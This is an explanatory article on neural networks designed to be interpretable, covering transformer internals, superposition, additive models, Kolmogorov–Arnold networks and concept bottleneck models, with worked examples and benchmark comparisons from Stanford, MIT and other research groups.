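# Designing neural networks that people can understand: methods, results, and the research at Stanford and MIT

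## How a neural network computes its output, and why it is hard to read

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It does this with layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. People write the arithmetic, but an automatic training process sets the weights, and a large model has billions of them. Interpretability is the study of how to explain, in terms people can follow, how this computation produces the output.

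Most interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a finished network. Many other researchers in universities and companies, including groups at Stanford and MIT, build networks whose internal steps people can read from the outset, or use findings about a network's mechanisms to decide what to build next. Their designs respond to specific difficulties in reading ordinary networks. Following a single computation from start to finish shows what those difficulties are.

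### One prompt through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, networks built from alternating attention and feed-forward layers. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a teaching tool that runs GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, in a web browser. In one example, the model first splits the phrase "Data visualization empowers" into four tokens, the units of text it works with: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers learned for that token during training, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the phrase.

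From then on each position carries a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Layers do not replace this vector; they add to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole of a layer in one line:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, and each head computes three further vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. In the example, a head multiplies the query of the last token, "powers", with the key of each token up to and including "powers". This gives four scores, which the head converts into four positive weights that sum to one. It mixes the four values in those proportions and adds the result to the running vector at "powers". That vector can then carry the information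 that "em" came before "powers" and "visualization" came before "em".

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron in the layer as comparing the running vector with a pattern stored in the neuron's incoming weights. A non-linear function turns the result into the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the running vector, so it adds a lot when the match is strong and little or nothing when it is poor.

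After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Users can set a "temperature", a number that divides all the logits before softmax is applied. In one display from Cho and colleagues, with five candidate tokens, "visualize" has a probability of about 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a high one, but the order of the candidates stays the same. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

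Anyone who has the weights can inspect every step of this computation. Because every component only adds to the running vector, Ferrando and colleagues can split the logit of any candidate word into a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original embedding. (The split is exact if one holds fixed a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range.) A researcher can therefore find, for example, that one head raised a word's logit by 0.8, but cannot tell from the sum what the head was responding to, or why.

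### Training fixes the result and leaves the steps open

Training a language model starts from random weights. The model takes in a passage of existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 25%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. The program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps over an enormous body of text.

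The loss does not depend on how a network computes its output. Two networks that compute the same probabilities in quite different ways have the same loss, and training does not favour the one a person could follow. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, illustrates this with a fire and a smoke alarm. Each predicts the other, so a model can score well without distinguishing cause from effect, even though the fire sets off the alarm and the alarm does not start the fire.

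Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that neural networks are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from the researcher Chris Olah. Developers choose the architecture, the broad kind of data and the training algorithm, but nobody specifies the mechanisms that result. Researchers at Anthropic, which Amodei runs, have traced a few of these mechanisms. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates an internal feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. Some of the intermediate steps make sense, but nobody wrote "Texas" into the procedure, and people had to find it by hand. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of such circuits, which are small sets of units and connections that carry out one task. Researchers had found a small number of them when he wrote.

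### Three features in two dimensions

Language models rarely have a separate neuron for each feature, meaning each property of the input that they represent. If they did, reading them would be tedious but straightforward, because one could label the neurons and follow the weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation called superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has units, but with some interference between them.

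The smallest case fits on a sheet of paper. Take a layer with two units, so that any state of the layer is a point in a plane, and three features to store: red, green and blue. Two features could lie along the two axes, at right angles, and never disturb each other, but that leaves no room for the third. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, instead place the three at 120 degrees to one another:

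red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores a combination by adding the vectors of the features present. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's own vector, which means multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results. Red with red gives 1. Red with green gives 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × (√3/2) = −1/2, as does every other pair of different features. This −1/2 is the interference, so when only red is present, the readings for green and blue are each off by half a unit.

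A common non-linear function, ReLU, repairs part of the damage by replacing negative numbers with zero:

| Features present | Stored vector | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly. When two are present, it recovers the right two, but at half strength. When three are present, they cancel out, and the layer is in the same state as when none are. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out a subtler collision, in which a dark red (red at one third, no green or blue) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds each of green and blue). If at most two features are ever present together, each point stands for only one colour.

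Superposition therefore works better when features are rare. Suppose each of the three features appears independently on half of all inputs. Two or more then appear together half the time, and superposition works poorly. If each appears on one input in twenty, two or more appear together on fewer than one input in a hundred. Elhage and colleagues found this effect in small networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

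Features usually overlap less than the two-dimensional example suggests, because most layers have many more dimensions. For n features in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two cannot be smaller than √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For three features in two dimensions this limit is 1/2, so the triangle is already the best arrangement. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it drops to about 0.03. A wide layer can therefore hold a great many features with little overlap between them, as long as few are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where each feature is either on or off, well-spread vectors allow exact recovery of which features are on. The number that can be on at once grows with the square root of d, even for the least favourable combinations.

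Turning the colour triangle by 30 degrees keeps every overlap the same but moves red to (0.87, 0.5), green to (−0.87, 0.5) and blue to (0, −1). The second unit now has the value 0.5 for both red and green. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists city names and date formats among the things that may set off a single neuron. If those were the features here instead of red and green, a researcher watching the second unit would see a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. This can happen in a network that works correctly, because training determines the directions of the features, and those directions need not line up with individual units.

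Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their small networks to real ones. Some neurons may also seem polysemantic only because researchers have missed what their inputs share. According to the press digest *Media Monitor* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire now argues that a neuron responding to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to the two, and uses this example to support a wider claim that ordinary networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

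### Reading a finished model

In post-hoc interpretation, researchers study a finished model with separate tools that had no part in its training. Three of these tools matter most for what follows.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of readable designs, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) likewise say that probes find correlations but do not establish causal use.

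Ablation tests whether the network uses a particular part. The researcher removes a head or a neuron, or fixes it at a neutral value, and measures how much worse the output gets. This gives firmer evidence about that part, on the inputs tested. Gao and colleagues object that such interventions give very fine-grained findings. A long list of components and their local effects is hard to combine into an account of what the whole model does.

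A sparse autoencoder is a second network that addresses superposition by rewriting the model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from 2024. Many of the features were easy to name, though Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, and whatever the model computes with the difference, called the reconstruction error, is missing from the dictionary's description.

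### Putting the readable parts on the path

The limits of all three tools concern faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. An explanation produced by a second system can always differ from what the model computes. The alternative is to build a model that computes its output using parts people can read. Gao and colleagues count a model as interpretable by design if its readable components are part of its own computation, so that changing them directly changes the output.

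A probe fails the test because the model runs the same without it. Sparse autoencoders are a less clear case. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until its model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which shows that features found after training can correspond to something causal. But the model produces its ordinary answers without the autoencoder, so the dictionary of features describes the model without being part of it. A concept bottleneck, which is a layer of named concepts that the prediction must go through, passes the test. When a user corrects the value of a concept, the rest of the network computes its answer from the corrected value.

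The definition also requires the parts to be readable, which is just as important as lying on the path and much harder to check. Every neuron in GPT-2 lies on the path, and changing one changes the output, yet most of them mean little to a human reader. Gao and colleagues concede that the field has no accepted measure of readability. Studies tend to report proxies such as sparsity or modularity, but a sparse feature can still be polysemantic. Some designs keep performance up by letting information flow around the readable part through a side channel. The survey still counts these as interpretable by design, although their explanations match the computation less closely.

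Gao and colleagues group the designs under five principles. Functional transparency means that each operation has a plain mathematical meaning. Concept alignment ties internal variables to human concepts. Representational decomposability keeps different factors in separate parts of the activation space. Explicit modularization sends each input through specialised modules. Latent sparsity induction pushes an otherwise standard network to use few connections or activations, as in transformers with most weights set to zero.

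In this kind of design, someone deliberately chooses part of a network's internal structure instead of letting it emerge through ordinary training. The choice can be built into the architecture, as with a concept layer, or into the loss. Bryon Aragam of Chicago Booth and three collaborators changed the loss. They add a small penalty during training whenever the relations a model has learned among its variables form a loop, so that fire may predict the alarm or the alarm may predict fire, but not both. In either case, training still sets the weights. Goodfire's *intentional design* essay calls it a common misconception that designers mean to write neural networks by hand or build human heuristics into them. Designers narrow the range of networks that training can reach, which has a drawback, because some of the networks they exclude might have performed better. Gao and colleagues list a difficulty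 of this kind for each of their five principles, including reduced expressive power, the need for labelled concepts and less stable training.

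## Networks built from functions that can be plotted

One of the oldest readable designs dates from 1986, when Hastie and Tibshirani proposed the generalized additive model. It predicts an outcome by adding up one curve per input:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here f₀ is a constant, and each fᵢ is a smooth function of a single input, learned from data. Anyone can plot these functions, and the plots together with the constant are the entire model.

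Suppose a city wants to predict how many bicycles people will hire in a given hour. The model starts with a constant of 200 and adds the value of each curve, which is +60 for a temperature of 24 degrees, +120 for 8 a.m. and −90 for light rain. It predicts 200 + 60 + 120 − 90 = 290 hires. A planner can see that rain lowered the prediction by 90, and can check whether the temperature curve turns down on very hot days, as it probably should.

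The rain curve is the same at every hour and every temperature, and this is where the model runs into trouble. Add an input for the type of day, and suppose the true averages are these:

| | 8 a.m. | 11 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 400 | 200 |
| Weekend | 100 | 300 |

Going from 11 a.m. to 8 a.m. adds 200 hires on a working day and removes 200 at the weekend, but an additive model must apply the same change to both. If the four cases are equally common, its best least-squares fit is 300 hires at both hours on a working day and 200 at both hours at the weekend, which is wrong by 100 in every case. Worse, the fitted hour curve is flat, so a planner who trusted the plot would conclude that the hour makes no difference.

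Adding pairwise terms, which are functions fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) of two inputs, fixes this. Lou and co-workers did so in 2013, as Gao and colleagues recount. A term that adds 100 for working days at 8 a.m. and weekends at 11 a.m., and subtracts 100 in the other two cases, makes all four predictions exact. For each pair, the reader has to study a surface instead of a curve, and there can be many pairs. Ten inputs have 45, and 100 inputs have 4,950. Each surface also needs enough data to estimate. Explainable boosting machines, from 2019, learn these terms with less computation. Neural additive models such as GAMI-Net and NODE-GAM give each input, or pair of inputs, its own small neural network. Readers don't need to look inside these networks, because they can plot each one's output over the whole range of its one or two inputs.

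These networks still cannot model interactions among three or more inputs. This makes them unsuitable for most work on images, where a single pixel carries almost no information without its neighbours.

### Coefficients that change with the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, took a different route at MIT. They kept the sum and let its coefficients depend on the input:

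f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each h is a concept score, which measures how strongly a property is present, and each θ is a relevance score, which measures how much that property counts for this input. Neural networks compute the relevance scores and can also compute the concept scores. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their relevance scores.

Without a further constraint, this formula explains nothing, because different relevance scores can give the same output. For example, the function f = x₁x₂ equals 6 at the point (3, 2). If the concepts are the inputs themselves, relevance scores of 2 and 0 give 2 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 6, which attributes the whole output to the first input. Scores of 0 and 3 also give 6, but attribute it all to the second. A network could switch between these two explanations from one point to the next.

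What distinguishes a real coefficient is that it predicts the effect of a small change. Raising x₂ from 2 to 2.1 raises f to 6.3, whereas the first explanation implies no change at all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each input, and J lists how fast each concept changes with each input. When the concepts are the raw inputs, the penalty is the distance between the relevance scores and the gradient. At (3, 2) the gradient is (2, 3), so the first explanation has a penalty of 3 and the second a penalty of 2. No pair of scores that gives the output of 6 has a penalty below about 1.7. A strong penalty therefore affects the function as well as the explanation, because it pushes training towards functions that are closer to linear around each input.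 The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The model lost little accuracy on small benchmarks. It classified 99.11% of handwritten digits in the MNIST test set correctly with no penalty, and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tried. On COMPAS, a data set about the risk of reoffending, its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for a plain logistic model. Its explanations were also much more stable than those from popular post-hoc methods on every data set Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared. When they added faint noise to a digit, the model's prediction hardly changed, but the post-hoc explanations changed considerably.

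Two parts of the design stay opaque. The relevance scores come from an ordinary deep network, so a user can see that a concept counted heavily but not why. When the network learns its own concepts, they also lack the names that people give in advance to the concepts in a concept bottleneck. People have to guess what each concept means from the training examples that score highest on it, such as a set of digits with diagonal strokes. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) calls concept explanations "often dubious" and applies the relevance scores to the raw inputs instead.

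B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, also give coefficients for each input, but read them directly from the arithmetic. An ordinary unit multiplies its input vector x by a weight vector w. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and computes

‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × (the sign of the cosine)

With B = 1 this is the ordinary product. With B = 2, an input whose cosine with the weights is 0.9 keeps 81% of its length, and one at 0.5 keeps only 25%. A unit gives a large output only when its weights point the same way as the input, so training aligns the weights with the patterns that matter for the task. For any one input, each unit acts as a fixed linear function, and a stack of them multiplies out to a single set of coefficients. These coefficients show how much each part of the input contributed to the output, but they don't separate the intermediate steps. In 2025 Wang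 and colleagues applied the method to language models by converting pretrained models and fine-tuning them. Gao and colleagues report that this makes explanations more faithful.

### Curves on every connection

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, return to the plotted curve and stack it in layers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, a paper from a group at MIT, Caltech and Northeastern that includes Max Tegmark, proposed them as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard network of weights and fixed non-linear units that also makes up a transformer's feed-forward layers. An MLP has a number on each connection. A KAN has a learnable function of one variable there, and its units only add:

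value of unit j in the next layer = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

One such layer with a single output is a generalized additive model. Two layers can fit patterns that one cannot. In the bicycle example, let the day be 1 for a working day and 0 for a weekend, and the hour be 1 for 8 a.m. and 0 for 11 a.m. If the first layer computes s = 2 × day + hour, then s is 3, 2, 1 or 0 in the four cases. A second curve that passes through 400, 200, 100 and 300 at those values gets every case right. The drawback is that the horizontal axis of the second curve is "twice the day plus the hour", a quantity with no existing name.

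The design takes its name from a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, which states that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded domain can be written with one-variable functions and addition alone:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p)), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n

But the theorem's inner functions can be jagged, even fractal, and no training procedure could be expected to find them. Liu and colleagues replaced the theorem's fixed shape with any number of layers and units, and expected most functions in science to break down into a few smooth steps. Their networks are therefore "inspired by" the theorem, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) stresses, and do not inherit its guarantee. Each curve is mainly a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that meet at grid points, and training adjusts their coefficients. A finer grid allows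 a more detailed curve.

### From data to a formula

Liu and colleagues use the function f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²) to show how a user could recover an equation from samples of x, y and f alone.

The network starts training with two inputs, five hidden units and one output, connected by 15 curves. The loss includes a penalty on the average size of each curve, plus an entropy term that favours a few large curves over many small ones. After training, four of the five hidden units contribute almost nothing. Pruning then deletes any hidden unit whose largest incoming curve or largest outgoing curve has an average size below 0.01, which leaves one hidden unit with three curves.

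When the user plots the network's functions, the curve from x looks like a sine wave, the curve from y looks like a parabola, and the curve from the hidden unit to the output looks like an exponential. The user picks the matching function for each curve from a menu (the software can suggest candidates), and the program fits the shifts and scalings, so that the curve from x becomes c·sin(ax + b) + d. A last round of training adjusts only those constants and reduces the error to the limit of the computer's precision. The program then prints the formula 1.0·exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), which a person can follow by eye. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the sine and the square each give 1, the hidden unit adds them to get 2, and the output is e², or about 7.39.

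A pruned network is sometimes simpler than the formula a person would have started from. For the relativistic addition of velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), Liu and colleagues built a five-layer KAN by hand, but pruning produced one with two layers. Two layers are enough because the formula equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v). Physicists call artanh u the rapidity. A user unfamiliar with rapidity would have had to recognise an inverse hyperbolic tangent from its plot.

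Liu and colleagues also tested a KAN on a harder problem, with real data from knot theory. Mathematicians working with DeepMind had used an MLP to find which properties of a knot predict its signature, a whole number that helps to tell knots apart. Their MLP had about 300,000 parameters and was 78.0% accurate. The KAN reached 81.6% with about 200 parameters, and its plots showed at once which of the 17 inputs mattered. This comparison did much to make KANs look efficient, but soon after the first version of the paper appeared, a group at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with 60 parameters gets 80%. Liu and colleagues added that result to their own table. The original MLP was far larger than such a small problem required.

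The knot formulas are a better guide to how readable the method is. The mathematicians' formula is a short fraction in three variables with an accuracy of 83.1%. The most accurate formula that the KAN produced unaided scored 84.0%, but it nests sines, tangents and exponentials and has more than twenty fitted constants. The program returned a formula close to the mathematicians' only when Liu and colleagues told it to look for a ratio of polynomials. Even though every curve in such a network can be plotted, the resulting formula may be too complicated for anyone to use.

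### Comparisons at equal size and equal cost

In the original tests, KANs needed far fewer parameters than MLPs to fit special functions from mathematical physics, but the two did about equally well on a set of equations from Feynman's textbooks. On one differential equation, a small KAN had a hundredth of the error of an MLP with a hundred times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues added that KANs typically took ten times as long to train as MLPs, and that problems whose answers are formulas may favour KANs because they are suited to formulas.

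A count of parameters also hides how much work each one causes. *PowerMLP* (2024) puts the arithmetic at under two operations per parameter in an MLP layer and over twenty in a KAN layer. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, therefore ran the contest twice, once with equal parameters and once with equal arithmetic. Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical assessment revised in September 2025, tabulate the averages:

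| Task | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular data, accuracy | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| Images, accuracy | 85.9% | 77.9% |
| Text, accuracy | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| Audio, accuracy | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| Formulas, error (lower is better) | 0.0074 | 0.0012 |

Since Hou and colleagues took these figures from Yu and colleagues, the two papers count as one piece of evidence on accuracy. The KANs' lead on formulas also depends on how the networks are matched. With equal numbers of parameters, KANs won on seven of eight formulas, but with equal amounts of arithmetic they won on two, lost on one and roughly tied on the rest. When Yu and colleagues gave the MLP spline activations too, it matched or beat the KAN on all eight. So the advantage came from the splines, and they detected no gain in accuracy from the KAN's distinctive feature, a separate curve on every connection.

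Hou and colleagues attribute the pattern to smoothness. Splines suit functions without sudden jumps. Most formulas have none, but images have sharp edges and text consists of discrete symbols. The table fits this explanation but cannot prove it alone. They also collect reports of KANs running between 1.36 and 100 times slower than MLPs, so wide a range that speed must depend heavily on the implementation and the task.

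Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed even in science, where KANs should do best. Hou and colleagues themselves cite KANs that predict the dynamics of power systems more accurately than earlier methods, with much smaller networks. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) reports that an MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, while the best KAN was much smaller and trained significantly faster. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that, on 12 structured datasets, KANs had about 16 times as many parameters as MLPs and took over 30 seconds to train, while MLPs rarely took more than five. A KAN has several parameters on each connection where an MLP has one, so it is smaller only when it can do the task with far fewer connections.

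### Inside a language model

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) replaced a transformer's feed-forward layers with KANs and tested separately whether the resulting model was readable and whether it performed well. Their main test model had six layers, 884,736 curves and about ten million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They used a program to reconstruct and measure every curve, and found that 88% were clearly non-linear and fewer than 1% were inactive. Removing the least active fifth of the curves hardly changed the loss, although pruning an ordinary MLP worked nearly as well.

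The curves were simple only when the grid was coarse. With a grid size of 2, 97% of the most active curves almost perfectly matched one of six stock functions, usually a cubic. The share fell to 19% at size 5 and 13% at size 10, and the models with these finer grids predicted text about as well or slightly worse. Part of the simplicity was present before training, since about 63% of the curves in an untrained network with the coarse grid already matched a stock function this closely.

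Ordinary MLPs and KAN variants performed almost equally well when each main design was trained ten times on a standard ten-million-word corpus. Their accuracies on a grammar test, where guessing scores 50%, were between 62.4% and 63.1%. The KAN variants that kept up with the MLPs share their learned functions across groups of units and use ordinary weights for the rest of the layer. The spline KAN, which has its own curve on every connection and is the version people can inspect most closely, scored about 59%. In larger trials, a KAN-style model the size of GPT-2 small had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.0, against 16.6 for the matched MLP, and KAN variants with 286 million parameters also did worse than an MLP baseline.

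Speed is another obstacle. Graphics processors are built to multiply large matrices and are inefficient at evaluating many small curves. On one graphics processor, the KAN-type layers ran 4.5 to 5.5 times slower than the MLP layer, even though they required nearly the same amount of arithmetic in theory. Alves and Vicente think specially written code could narrow the gap.

Faster code would not make the curves easier to understand. Someone who looked at one curve per second, without stopping, would need ten days to get through this small model. A KAN for a problem in dynamics can be much smaller. The one in *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) has two inputs and 20 curves, which fit on a page. Its inputs are also quantities that the user chose and can name, like rainfall in the bicycle model or the measured properties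 of a knot. In a transformer, the input to each first-layer curve is one coordinate of the running vector, and because of superposition, that coordinate can carry pieces of many unrelated features. A reader can therefore see from the plot exactly what the network does with the number without knowing what the number represents.

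## Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose and name the quantities that a network must compute before it produces an answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a paper from Stanford and Google, described the version that most later work builds on. It has two parts:

input x → g → concept scores → f → prediction

The first part, g, turns an input such as a knee X-ray into a list of scores for concepts such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The second part, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. To convert an ordinary image classifier, a designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to match its concept. People must label the concepts in the training images, but the finished model takes only the image as input.

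Suppose that f is a simple weighted sum, with both concepts and the severity graded from 0 to 3:

severity = 0.3 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.8 × bone spurs

For one X-ray, g gives 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, so f predicts 0.3 + 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.4. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the 2 to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.8. In a network that predicts the concepts alongside the severity, the same correction would not change the predicted severity, because the network does not compute it from the concepts.

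A correction like this changes a value inside the model and doesn't show what causes the patient's condition. For example, swelling might be a good sign of arthritis without causing it, and correcting the model's value for swelling could still improve the prediction.

### Two losses, combined in three ways

Training uses a concept loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labelled concepts, and a task loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine the two losses.

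Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept values. In use, f then has to work with imperfect scores from g, which differ from the values it was trained on. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces, so f can learn to give less weight to a concept that g often gets wrong. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

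task loss + λ × concept loss

so that g can shift its concept scores whenever this improves the prediction. With λ near zero the result is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential model.

The knee data contained 36,369 X-rays with ten concepts that radiologists had graded. The bird data contained 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird its species' majority label for each attribute. For example, if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they labelled all crows that way.

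| Model | Knee severity, typical error on a 0–3 scale | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were no less accurate than the ordinary network, and a sequential bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. On bird photos, the bottleneck models were between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points less accurate. The concepts were harder to recover from the ordinary network, which was not trained to represent them. Linear probes on it got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

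A program simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy in identifying birds also rose substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of attributes. The independent models benefited most because their second part had learned from true values. The gains for birds are somewhat optimistic, because real birdwatchers make mistakes and members of a species do not all look alike.

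Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint model in 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so during training the concept appears against many backgrounds and is less tied to any one of them.

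One jointly trained knee model, with a λ of only 0.01, performed slightly worse when given the true concepts in place of its own scores. Its second part had learned to rely on information in those scores other than the concepts they were named for.

### How a concept score carries hidden information

Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a demonstration with handwritten digits, in which a model has to tell odd from even using only two active concepts. Suppose these are "is a 3" and "is a 4". An 8 and a 9 are neither, so both concepts are truly 0 for both digits and give no help in telling them apart. But g produces probabilities, and an 8 looks a little like a 3, while a 9 looks a little like a 4:

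| Digit | True concepts | Scores from g | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 0 | 0.08, 0.01 | Even |
| 9 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.07 | Odd |

The function f can learn from these numbers that a slightly raised score for "3" indicates an even number, although 3 is odd. A person looking at the scores would conclude that both concepts are absent and see no basis for the correct answer.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the extra information about the answer y that the soft scores ĉ contain once the yes-or-no concepts c are known:

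leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty. If 8s and 9s are equally common, knowing that both concepts are absent leaves one bit of uncertainty about the answer. The scores in the table remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit. Scores can also leak information about other concepts. For example, a score for black wings might give more information about the shape of the beak than the true label for black wings does.

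Accurate concept predictions do not rule out leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar concept and task accuracy but leak to different degrees. A more direct test uses only concepts that should be useless for predicting the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then trains one classifier on the true values of the most weakly correlated concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the second classifier does better, the scores contain information about the answer that the true values do not.

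In 2023, Yan and colleagues replaced a model's concepts with random words and got similar accuracy, according to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026). When there are at least about half as many concepts as units in the layer below, a final layer that uses all the concept scores can reconstruct the original activations, whatever the concepts are called.

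### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. This makes the 8 and the 9 identical again, but it also discards genuine uncertainty by treating a score of 0.51 like one of 0.99. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a variant by Havasi and co-workers that draws yes-or-no values at random according to the scores and averages the resulting predictions. This keeps some of the uncertainty but requires running f many times.

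Rounding cannot make up for a concept missing from the list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model may have to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. When a bird model has fewer concepts, the training methods that limit leakage lose the most accuracy.

A side channel supplies the missing information openly, by giving f some unnamed units alongside the concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with both a set of known concepts and an unnamed part of this kind. A side channel restores accuracy but makes corrections unreliable. If the radiologist sets bone spurs to 0 while the side channel still carries signs of a spur, the prediction may hardly change. Designers can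 train the channel to exclude information about the named concepts, but reliable corrections then depend on that training having worked.

Concept embeddings replace each concept's single score with a vector. The vector for "black wings" can record how dark the wings are or where the black is, which helps accuracy. The user still sees one probability, calculated from the vector, but f uses the whole vector. This allows more leakage than a single score does and hides more of the computation from the user.

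Other designs model how concepts depend on one another. A basic concept bottleneck predicts each concept separately, so correcting one leaves the rest unchanged. According to Gao and colleagues, Vandenhirtz and co-workers instead learned a joint distribution over the concepts in 2024. If a user confirms that a bird has black wings, such a model can also raise its probability for a black tail, so the user has fewer corrections to make. But changing one concept may now change others, and the model may adjust them wrongly for a bird with an unusual combination of features.

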